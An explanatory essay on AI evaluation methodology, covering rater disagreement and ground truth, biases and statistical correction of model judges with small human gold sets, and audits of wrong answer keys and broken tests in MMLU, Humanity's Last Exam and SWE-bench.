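Ratings on a scale need a measure that penalizes small errors less than large ones. In one of the contest's datasets, four raters judged how similar two questions were in meaning, from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average is 1.25, which is more than two points from any of their ratings.

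The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A model that puts all its probability on 1 is (4 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3.25 points away from these raters. A model that puts half on −2 and half on 4 is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 points away, because its predictions are split in much the same way as the ratings.

The contest also asked systems to predict each rater's answers. On a test of irony in nine languages, the best system got about 28.9% of the labels wrong, only slightly better than the 31.6% or so from always guessing the most common label. Systems did much better on the pairs of questions, which the same four raters had judged. The best system was off by 8% of the scale on average, compared with 36% for the simple guess. But the leading systems there also used the raters' written explanations, which probably made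 the ratings easier to predict. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't test whether systems could predict the answers of raters they hadn't seen before.

Ten labels are also a small sample. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the standard error of that 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. The share in the population the raters represent could easily be 75%. A model that predicted 75% would then be right but would score worse than model B. Aroyo and Welty found that 15 raters per sentence was the fewest that gave a stable pattern across their sentences, and they expected the number to differ for other tasks. Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question if the aim is a statistically significant majority.

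Adding more raters won't help if they don't report what they think. Munir and colleagues describe workers who guess what the client wants because they might not be paid for an unusual answer. Their labels would agree more often than their opinions do, and a model that matched the labels would look well calibrated to the workers' opinions even though they hadn't reported them.

Plank found in 2022 that most papers proposing methods for learning from disagreement still scored those methods against single labels. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this partly to models usually having to give one output. For example, a moderation system must either remove a comment or leave it up, and knowing that 60% of raters call it toxic doesn't settle which is better.

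Scoring a model against the distribution of raters' labels still relies on a single ground truth. It replaces the question "Is this comment toxic?" with "What share of these people would call it toxic?", which has one right answer. The metric remains subjective because that answer depends on the raters' opinions.

### Choosing the question and answering it

The constructivists' examples show that people choose which question a ground truth answers, but not that all answers are equally good. Once someone has defined the 14 types of terrain on Mars, labeling a sand dune as bedrock is wrong. The two sets of terrain labels don't contradict each other, because a patch of ground can belong both to a narrow type and to the broader class that contains it.

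The crater example depends on there being a correct answer. Högberg and colleagues write that the survey probably labelled some "genuinely fresh" impacts as not fresh, which makes sense only if a crater has an age regardless of which images exist. The labels recorded whether images could show that a crater was new, which is narrower than the word "fresh" suggests. A clearer name for the label would have removed most of the problem.

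Jaton's researchers made much the same distinction while planning their survey. One of them said that the choice of what is salient is "really fuzzy", but that people rarely disagree about where a tree ends. In 2008, two researchers had already improved an answer key on this basis. They noticed that Liu's rectangles included some of the background, so a program that traced an object precisely could score lower than one that roughly filled the box. They drew outlines of the objects in 300 of the images. People made both keys, but the outlines show more accurately where the object is.

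Raters sometimes appear to disagree when they are answering different questions. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features. One sentence in Aroyo and Welty's study was about a doctor who discovered the link between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labelled it as saying that one causes the other. Lay raters didn't, because the sentence doesn't say so. The experts were right about the medicine, but the task was to label what the sentence said.

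The same distinction limits where perspectivism applies. Suppose that six of ten radiologists see a tumour on a scan, and a biopsy then confirms it. A model that gave a 95% probability of a tumour was closer to the truth than one that gave 60%, but scoring against the distribution of readings would favour the second model. The four radiologists who saw no tumour were wrong, rather than offering another valid perspective, but their readings are still worth keeping because they show that the scan is hard to read.

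In practice, critics of a single ground truth also rely on a notion of error. Aroyo and Welty screen out raters who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. Munir and colleagues support using raters with direct experience of a subject by citing a finding that such raters were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowd workers, a comparison that requires treating some answers as right.

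However, the question can't always be separated from the answer. When the hospital managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", they could have been correcting a mistake or changing what they meant by "abnormal". People who argue about whether a comment is toxic are often arguing about what should count as toxic. And when the makers of a dataset don't record their choices, later users may be unable to tell which question the labelers were answering. This last problem seems to me the best reason to take constructivism seriously, and accepting it doesn't require denying that facts exist.

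### Where realists and constructivists agree

Högberg and colleagues reply to several objections, including that a ground truth is simply the best available representation of natural facts. They answer that other choices would have produced a different ground truth, and that people who ignore this will find it harder to make better choices. A realist, who thinks that labels can be right or wrong about a world that exists independently of the labels, can accept both points. The phrase "better choices" even suggests that some ground truths are better than others.

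Another objection is that experts are like oracles, who are always right, or like sensors, which record facts neutrally. Högberg and colleagues reply that medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. This is good evidence that experts aren't oracles, but weaker evidence that they aren't like sensors, since a thermometer that gives slightly different readings each time still measures temperature.

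Högberg and colleagues say that collecting more data, or more kinds of data, might improve performance across different settings but can't remove the need to choose what to collect and how to label it. They concede that their proposals mean extra work and expense, but think these are worthwhile because the alternative is to overestimate how well models perform and then use them in settings they don't suit.

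Realists and constructivists can agree on most of what an evaluator should do. Both have reason to want a record of how people chose the items and labels, and a statement of where the results apply. Both can also support Plank's request that researchers publish each rater's labels, which a realist can use to look for errors. Jaton's later essay, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, suggests that social scientists and computer scientists could write such records together.

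Constructivists and realists would respond differently when two ground truths conflict. If a tumour detector scored differently against biopsies and against radiologists' readings, a constructivist might report both scores and explain how each set of labels was produced. A realist would want to know why the labels differ, and would normally trust the biopsies. Saliency has no equivalent of a biopsy, so both would probably report a separate score for each set of labels, and a camera maker could use the score from the set whose pictures look most like its customers' own.

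## The case for model judges corrected by a small trusted set

Realists and constructivists both want careful human labels, but these take a lot of expert time, as they did for GDPval and DeepFact. Some evaluators conclude that people should label only a sample. A cheap grader, usually another AI model, marks all the outputs. People label a few hundred of them, and the evaluator uses those labels to measure the grader's errors and correct the overall score.

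This method can work even if the model judge is inaccurate. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high is usable once somebody has checked it with a known weight. A model judge's errors are less regular, so correcting them takes more than one trusted example.

A corrected score takes its ground truth from the gold set, so an evaluator who wants experts' opinions needs experts to label that set, especially if the judge leans towards the crowd's opinions. The usual correction methods also assume that every item has one right label, which isn't true of indeterminate items.

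### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs. Its prompt contains the task, the output, a grading standard such as a rubric or reference answer, and often a few worked examples. The judge returns a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two outputs. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), once model judges agreed well enough with people on many open-ended tasks, developers began using them to compare models, reward models in training and filter synthetic data.

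Model judges have well-known biases towards long answers, answers with lists, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, add that judges avoid extreme grades. The biases vary a lot between judges. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested 15 judges and found that GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheap model, chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, although it marked down obvious padding. This bias was strong in several cheap models and weak or absent in the most capable ones, although two of the capable ones were tested on only one set of answers.

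Newer models are also biased. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, but with source labels and blocks of evidence added to one of them. The right verdict was a tie, but on one set of questions GPT-5.5 picked the answer with the citations 85.8% of the time. Telling judges to ignore citations largely removed this bias, but the stricter instructions also made them declare ties between answers that differed, including pairs in which human annotators had clearly preferred the one with complete reasoning. Judges did much better when one step removed the citations and a second compared what was left.

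Evaluators can't fix every bias this way, because nobody has a complete list of the biases. A statistical correction works without such a list because it measures the combined effect of all the judge's errors.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a chatbot's answers. Two numbers describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it passes. Its passes come from both groups:

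observed rate = TPR × true pass rate + FPR × (1 − true pass rate)

Rearranging gives

true pass rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The evaluator estimates the two rates from the gold set. If the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, then

true pass rate = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 66.7%

As a check, if 600 of 900 answers are good, the judge passes 540 of those and 90 of the 300 bad ones, for a total of 630, or 70% of all answers.

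Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Here the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel, so its 70% is only 3 points too high. The correction matters more for weak chatbots, which the judge overrates, and strong ones, which it underrates. The same judge would report 42% for a chatbot with only 20% good answers and 87% for one with 95%.

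The formula becomes unstable as the two rates approach each other, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates.

| TPR | FPR | Difference | Effect of a 1-point error in the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.7 points |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5 points |
| 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 25 points |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | No estimate possible |

In the last row, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about quality. Real judges can come close to this. When Chen and colleagues asked two models to predict which of two answers Arena's voters had preferred, the difference between the rates ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. At 0.14, a 1-point error becomes a 7-point error.

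### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method doesn't use the error rates at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and a great many machine predictions. In a model evaluation, the judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator adds the average gap between the two on that sample:

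estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (human − judge) on the gold set

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On a gold set of 400 other answers, people pass 62% and the judge passes 69%. The estimate is

0.70 + (0.62 − 0.69) = 0.63

Because the gold set is a random sample, the gap between the human and judge averages there is an unbiased estimate of the gap everywhere. This is true however bad the judge is and whatever the cause of its errors. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. With N answers in the large set and n in the gold set,

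variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

The second term depends on how often the human and the judge disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 of the 400 gold answers. The judge passes 44 that the human fails, and fails 16 that the human passes. The variance of the difference is 60/400 − 0.07² ≈ 0.145, so the standard error is

√(0.21/10,000 + 0.145/400) ≈ 0.020

or 2 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.4 points, and it would take about 610 of them to get down to 2. The judge has therefore saved about 210 labels. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gold set, so having the judge grade a million answers would hardly help.

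This method saves labels only if the difference between human and judge varies less than the human labels do. If the two had disagreed on 100 of the 400 answers, the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. A weighted version avoids this problem:

estimate = human mean on the gold set + λ × (judge's mean on the large set − judge's mean on the gold set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the smallest variance. In this example, that λ is about 0.68. The table compares the methods on the same figures.

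| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 0.5 points, but biased | None would match it, because it is biased |
| Human labels alone | 62% | 2.4 points | 400 |
| Misclassification correction | 63.5% | 2.7 points | About 320 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 63% | 2.0 points | About 610 |
| Weighted version | 62.7% | 1.8 points | About 720 |

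The misclassification correction does worse here than the human labels alone. It uses the gold set only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that 62% of the gold answers were good. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples this correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect, and that for pass-or-fail grades no standard method beats the weighted version.

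The error rates can still be worth estimating because they show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use them to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit, such as 25%. They calculate the failure rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, and lower that figure to allow for uncertainty about the judge. They certify the model only if its reported failure rate is below the lowered figure. A good model is less likely to pass with this method than with prediction-powered inference, and if the judge is weak enough, using the human labels alone works better. Feng and colleagues accept this because the error rates help an evaluator choose a judge.

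When gold labels are scarce, estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts each rate to a range that the gold set supports, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. A version that also groups answers by the judge's confidence cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested.

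### Two trials of the correction

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models. They used a random tenth of the votes as a gold set, hid the rest, and estimated Claude's win rate from the judges' verdicts. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the judge's uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The weighted method's intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as they should, and were 27 to 30 points wide. The misclassification correction gave nearly useless intervals, 76 to 96 points wide.

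This is good evidence that the weighted method protects an evaluator from a bad judge, but not that the judges helped. Each gold set had only 41 to 49 votes, and by a rough calculation those votes alone would have given intervals 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges apparently contributed nothing.

In the second trial, which went better, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) measured how many of a search engine's first four results were relevant. People labelled the results of 30 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged those of 60,000. Adding the model's judgments reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more searches would have. Judging all 60,000 searches cost $946, but 3,000 gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47.

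Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a shop's search system, with 100 human labels and two hours of expert work. The judge alone couldn't tell the versions apart, but the method produced a ranking that a live trial with customers confirmed. A random ordering of three systems would be right one time in six, so this evidence is encouraging but modest. Divekar warns that the gold set has to come from the same distribution as the large set. If people label last year's searches and the judge grades this year's, the correction may be wrong.

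### How many labels a judge can save

The number of human labels a judge can save depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the true labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the evaluator needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the human labels that would be needed without it, so a correlation of 0.7 saves about half of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better than this for pass-or-fail grades if people label a random sample. They also proved that a judge can save at most half the labels when its verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, because ρ² is then at most 0.5.

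Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the model's answers correctly. The judge then makes mistakes as often as the model does, so measuring the judge's accuracy takes nearly as much work as measuring the model's directly.

A high rate of agreement with people doesn't guarantee even that saving. Suppose three judges grade the same 100 answers, 90 good and 10 bad, and each judge agrees with the true labels on exactly 90 of them.

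| Judge | Bad answers failed | Good answers failed | Reported pass rate | Largest possible saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% | None |
| Misses half the bad answers | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | 20% |
| Too strict | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 80% | 44% |

The middle judge's pass rate is exactly right, but it saves less than half as many labels as the strict judge. An evaluator can't know that a judge's errors cancel without checking its verdicts against human labels. Developers often justify a judge by its agreement rate, which is weak evidence unless they also report what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

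In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that judges saved more than half the labels only when leading models graded much weaker ones. The savings were often far smaller, particularly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The experiments used models from 2024, but the proof depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it also applies when a new judge grades an equally new model.

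In many practical uses, the limit is less severe than it looks. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could in principle reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter. Judging can also be much easier than doing the task, for example when the judge only has to compare an answer with an answer key. The limit matters most when a developer wants to grade the best available model on hard, open-ended work, for which human labels are also most expensive.

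The evaluator also needs gold labels for each model tested, because a judge may overrate one model's answers and underrate another's. Testing 20 models with 400 gold labels each would take 8,000 labels. The correction applies only to the average and doesn't identify which of the 10,000 answers the judge got wrong, so it is little help to a developer who wants to find the bad answers or use each verdict as a training reward.

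### Ranking models with no gold set

In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when an evaluator can tell which model is better without gold labels. With pass-or-fail grades, the ranking is recoverable if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. This follows from the misclassification formula, because if the TPR and FPR are fixed and the TPR is higher, a higher observed rate always means a higher true rate, even when the true rates are unknown.

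The assumption of equal error rates can fail badly. In an example based on a proof by Dorner and colleagues, a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers become the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A scores 95 because it matches the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong. Model B is more accurate but scores 85, because it shares only 5 of the judge's errors.

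With three or more grades, a judge can rank two models wrongly even if its error rates are the same for both. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 3. It gives model A a 1 for half its answers and a 2 for the other half, an average of 1.5. It gives model B a 1 for 70% of its answers and a 3 for the rest, an average of 1.6. If the judge is always right, B is better. But if the judge gives a 1 to half of all answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other mistakes, then every one of A's answers could deserve a 2, and A would be better by 2.0 to 1.6. The grades are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which model is better.

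Vossler and colleagues suggest varying the assumptions about the judge and checking whether the ranking changes. The rankings were stable on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, but not on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. Rankings from judges alone may therefore often be right, but an evaluator needs some trusted labels to know which ones are.

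### When correcting for length makes rankings worse

A common way to handle a judge's liking for long answers is to estimate the bias from the judge's own comparisons and subtract it. The evaluator starts with the Bradley-Terry model and adds a term for length, so that the judge's choice between answers a and b depends on

(quality of a − quality of b) + c × (length of a − length of b)

where c is the strength of the bias. Xu and colleagues showed that the comparisons can't determine c if each answer has its own unknown quality. Suppose a long answer keeps beating a short one. It may be better, or the judge may just like length. Raising c and lowering the estimated quality of each answer in proportion to its length leaves every predicted choice exactly the same. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about c, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this.

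A program will still produce an estimate because it starts from an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. The correction works when that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues tested five cheap judges on sets of answers built so that length was unrelated to quality. With the correction, the judges' rankings found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the five best answers.

When longer answers are better, correcting for length removes some of the credit they should get. On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that were found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, the share fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is less convincing because its reference rankings came from GPT-4, which ranks detailed answers higher.

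Position bias is easier to measure, because the evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders. Xu and colleagues test for length bias in a similar way, by writing the same content in a short and a long version. Any consistent preference between the two must come from the length. If rewriting is impractical, they suggest collecting a few trusted comparisons and correcting for length only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per setting, although those trials drew on only 60 sets of answers. But even with 40 comparisons, it allowed the correction in only 59% of the trials where length was a real bias.

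### Errors in the judge's prompt and in the gold set

A judge's score can also depend on the examples in its prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four graded examples in its prompt to judge another model's answers to questions about videos. With three "Yes" examples and one "No", the other model's measured accuracy on one benchmark was 82.2%, 26.8 points higher than the average for the other sets of examples. On a second benchmark it rose by 15.6 points. Three "No" examples and one "Yes" produced no matching fall.

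Only one set of examples was skewed towards "Yes", and it also had a different mix of question types, so the skew may not explain the whole increase. But the researchers found a smaller effect in the same direction with single examples. They also had human labels for 200 answers per benchmark. On the first benchmark, people accepted 56.5% of these answers, while the judge with the skewed prompt accepted 86%, wrongly accepting 66 answers and wrongly rejecting 7.

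A gold set would have revealed this. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 29.5-point gap from 82.2% and give 52.7%. The same correction for the other prompts gives about 56%, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error. The correction works only if the judge grades the gold set with the same prompt as everything else. Balancing the examples is also an easy precaution.

The gold set may contain a model's judgments. In the video study, two people disagreed on 30 of the 200 answers for the first benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke the ties. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a more extreme case from his own work, a benchmark of 54 code directories with quality scores from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored only 15 of them. Wahi's team tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to score the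 other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this puts a model in the position his paper argues against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the scoring model would look accurate on those 39 directories. The 0.3-point figure is also probably too favourable, because it comes from the 15 directories the team used for tuning. For the same reason, those 15 can't serve as a gold set for correcting the other 39, so engineers would have to score some directories that weren't used for tuning.

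## How often the reference answers are wrong

A gold set can correct a model judge only if its labels are right, and mechanical checks also depend on correct reference answers. Rerunning a test can't reveal errors in its answer key, so someone has to check the key itself.

Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three kinds of flaw in test items: ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key, and grading faults, such as accepting "4" but marking "$4.00" wrong. In 2021, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers who checked them judged 54% to be wrong. Audits of harder tests have since found much higher rates, but some of those rates apply only to the questions the auditors chose to examine.

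### Wrong keys in MMLU

Students helped collect the questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from free online sources. Some errors are copying mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes cases in which the source gives the answer as B and MMLU records it as C. For the same project, people re-annotated 5,700 of the questions, a set known as MMLU-Redux.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published an audit of MMLU's answer key on December 1, 2026. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key's. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in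 61. One of the other two questions had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that neither the models nor the key had.

One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

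The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions, but this is a minimum. The comparison also included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of them. If the models unanimously reject about 40% of wrong keys in general, the 63 imply about 157 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. This estimate is probably low, because it assumes that the two audits found errors independently, and both would tend to catch the most obvious ones.

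### Tests made of questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its makers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted a question only if leading models couldn't answer it. The makers' own paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that about 13,000 questions the models couldn't answer went to expert reviewers, who were not expected to fully verify each solution. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

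Keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models can solve 90% of the other 950. Only 95 of those 950 pass the filter, but nearly all of the 50 bad ones do, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 34% (50/145).

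*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this pattern in a collection of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. At most three of the ten gave the official answer for 13% of all the questions, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed. For example, one official answer was "photoshop", which only one of the ten people had given. These official answers are doubtful but not necessarily wrong, since an unpopular answer can still be right.

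Several groups have checked HLE. Its makers hired students from leading US universities to solve 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault this revealed, and then repeated the exercise with 200 more. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, checked all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of a literature-searching agent and outside experts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, includes a close review of 99 physics questions.

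| Who checked | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's makers | Second sample of 200, all subjects | Experts still disagreed with the answer after discussion | 15.4% |
| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | About 18% |
| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagreed | 25% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicted the answer | About 30% |
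| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | The answer was wrong or physically impossible | 16% |

The error rate depends heavily on the rule for counting faults. HLE's makers defend the lower figure by arguing that a reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that supported an answer the others had rejected. Some questions also ask for the most plausible of several options, whereas outside reviewers had looked for proof that the option was right. These are fair points, but either figure should worry an evaluator who wants every answer to be unambiguous, as HLE's makers say theirs are. FutureHouse put about another 20% of the answers in a "nuanced" category, where the verdict depends on interpretation. For example, the answer to a physics question about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles, which the question doesn't state. The answer key is based on ten million,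 but one million is equally standard.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of wrong keys is lower than the 73% of questions that were repaired or left uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation that comes with an answer, which doesn't affect scores, and about half the answers to the questions that failed the first check were fully valid. But many of the others were plainly wrong. One question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The theoretical rate is exactly 1, but the answer in the key was less than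 1, on the grounds that computations on a graphics chip produce small numerical differences.

### Test suites that reject correct code

Tests used in place of an answer key can also be wrong for the task. In the audit that led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

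This rate applies only to those 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3, one of its older models, had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks whose tests reject correct solutions end up in such a sample for the same reason that wrong keys end up in HLE. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the full set of 500 would be 16.4%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because a task that o3 always passed may have tests that are too easy to pass. It is very unlikely to be near 59%.

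Flaws in even 16.4% of tasks matter a great deal when scores are high. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, but by July 2026 it had audited that test too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates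 that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole benchmark, and it leaves out any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag.

The two audits turned up four main kinds of fault.

Some tests require details that the task never mentions. One task from SWE-bench Verified is to add support for type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds) to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution without that function fails. Tests of this kind affected 35.5% of the 138 tasks.

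Other tests check for features that the task description doesn't mention, a problem that affected 18.8% of the tasks. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one missing solution to a type of equation. The original programmer had fixed that and two other problems in a single pull request, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests for the other two.

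Weak tests let incomplete work pass. One SWE-bench Pro task, from the forum program NodeBB, requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so they never check whether registration works without one. The agents estimated that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had weak tests and the engineers estimated 9.4%, the largest difference between the two groups.

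Finally, a prompt may lead a model towards behaviour that the tests reject. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has an operator that checks whether a value "is not one of" the values in a list. An early version had a bug that made the operator do the reverse, and SWE-bench Pro includes a test written for that version. The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the operator should return "true", but a model's code passes the test only if it returns "false".

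The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so it failed about 144 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. By the agents' count, weak tests could explain about 30 of those passes. For the rest, the model may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them from training, or some of the tasks judged broken in the audit may be usable.

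### Judging the answer key

In all these audits, the auditors used judgement to correct a standard that a program then applies. The truth source is still a fact, because whether imports reduce GDP doesn't depend on who checks the answer key. But auditors make mistakes too. OpenAI's agents and engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks, and their counts of broken tasks differed by 49. Their views of what was wrong overlapped in only 74% of the categories the agents had flagged.

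Agreement among models is easy to measure, and Yue and Vance's results suggest that it is excellent evidence of whether an answer key is right. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), also supports this. On seven questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key, and six of those questions were flawed. However, all 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and the key was right for most of them.

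Models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among twelve of them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both got a question about an image wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would have done so about 27% of the time. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers agreed. On MedQA, a standard medical test, 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On the much harder MedXpertQA, 79.0% were, and bad keys are unlikely to explain most of that. Unanimous disagreement with the key is good evidence of a bad key when the question is easy for the models, since they would rarely all miss it, but poor evidence when the question is hard.

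Outside evidence does more to correct wrong answers than asking for another opinion. *Unanimously Wrong* reports that models given retrieved counter-evidence abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong unanimous answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate, with no new evidence, changed none of 746 answers.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys for 612 medical questions. The model answered each question before rating its key, without knowing what other models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined all 136 criticisms and upheld 125. The design is sensible, but a second reviewer with the same gaps in medical knowledge as the first would accept a mistaken criticism. The team has released the disputed questions so that clinicians can check them.

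### How the worse model can win

Wrong answer keys do more harm when one model repeats the wrong answers and another doesn't than when they lower every model's score equally. Suppose a test has 2,000 questions and 5% of the keys are wrong. Model A correctly answers 98% of the questions with correct keys and all 100 of the questions with wrong keys, so it gets no credit for those 100. Model B correctly answers 95% of the questions with correct keys and repeats the wrong key on 80 of the other 100. Model B scores 94.25% and Model A scores 93.1%, even though Model A answers more questions correctly.

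| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 1,900 sound questions | 1,862 | 1,805 |
| Points on the 100 questions with wrong keys | 0 | 80 |
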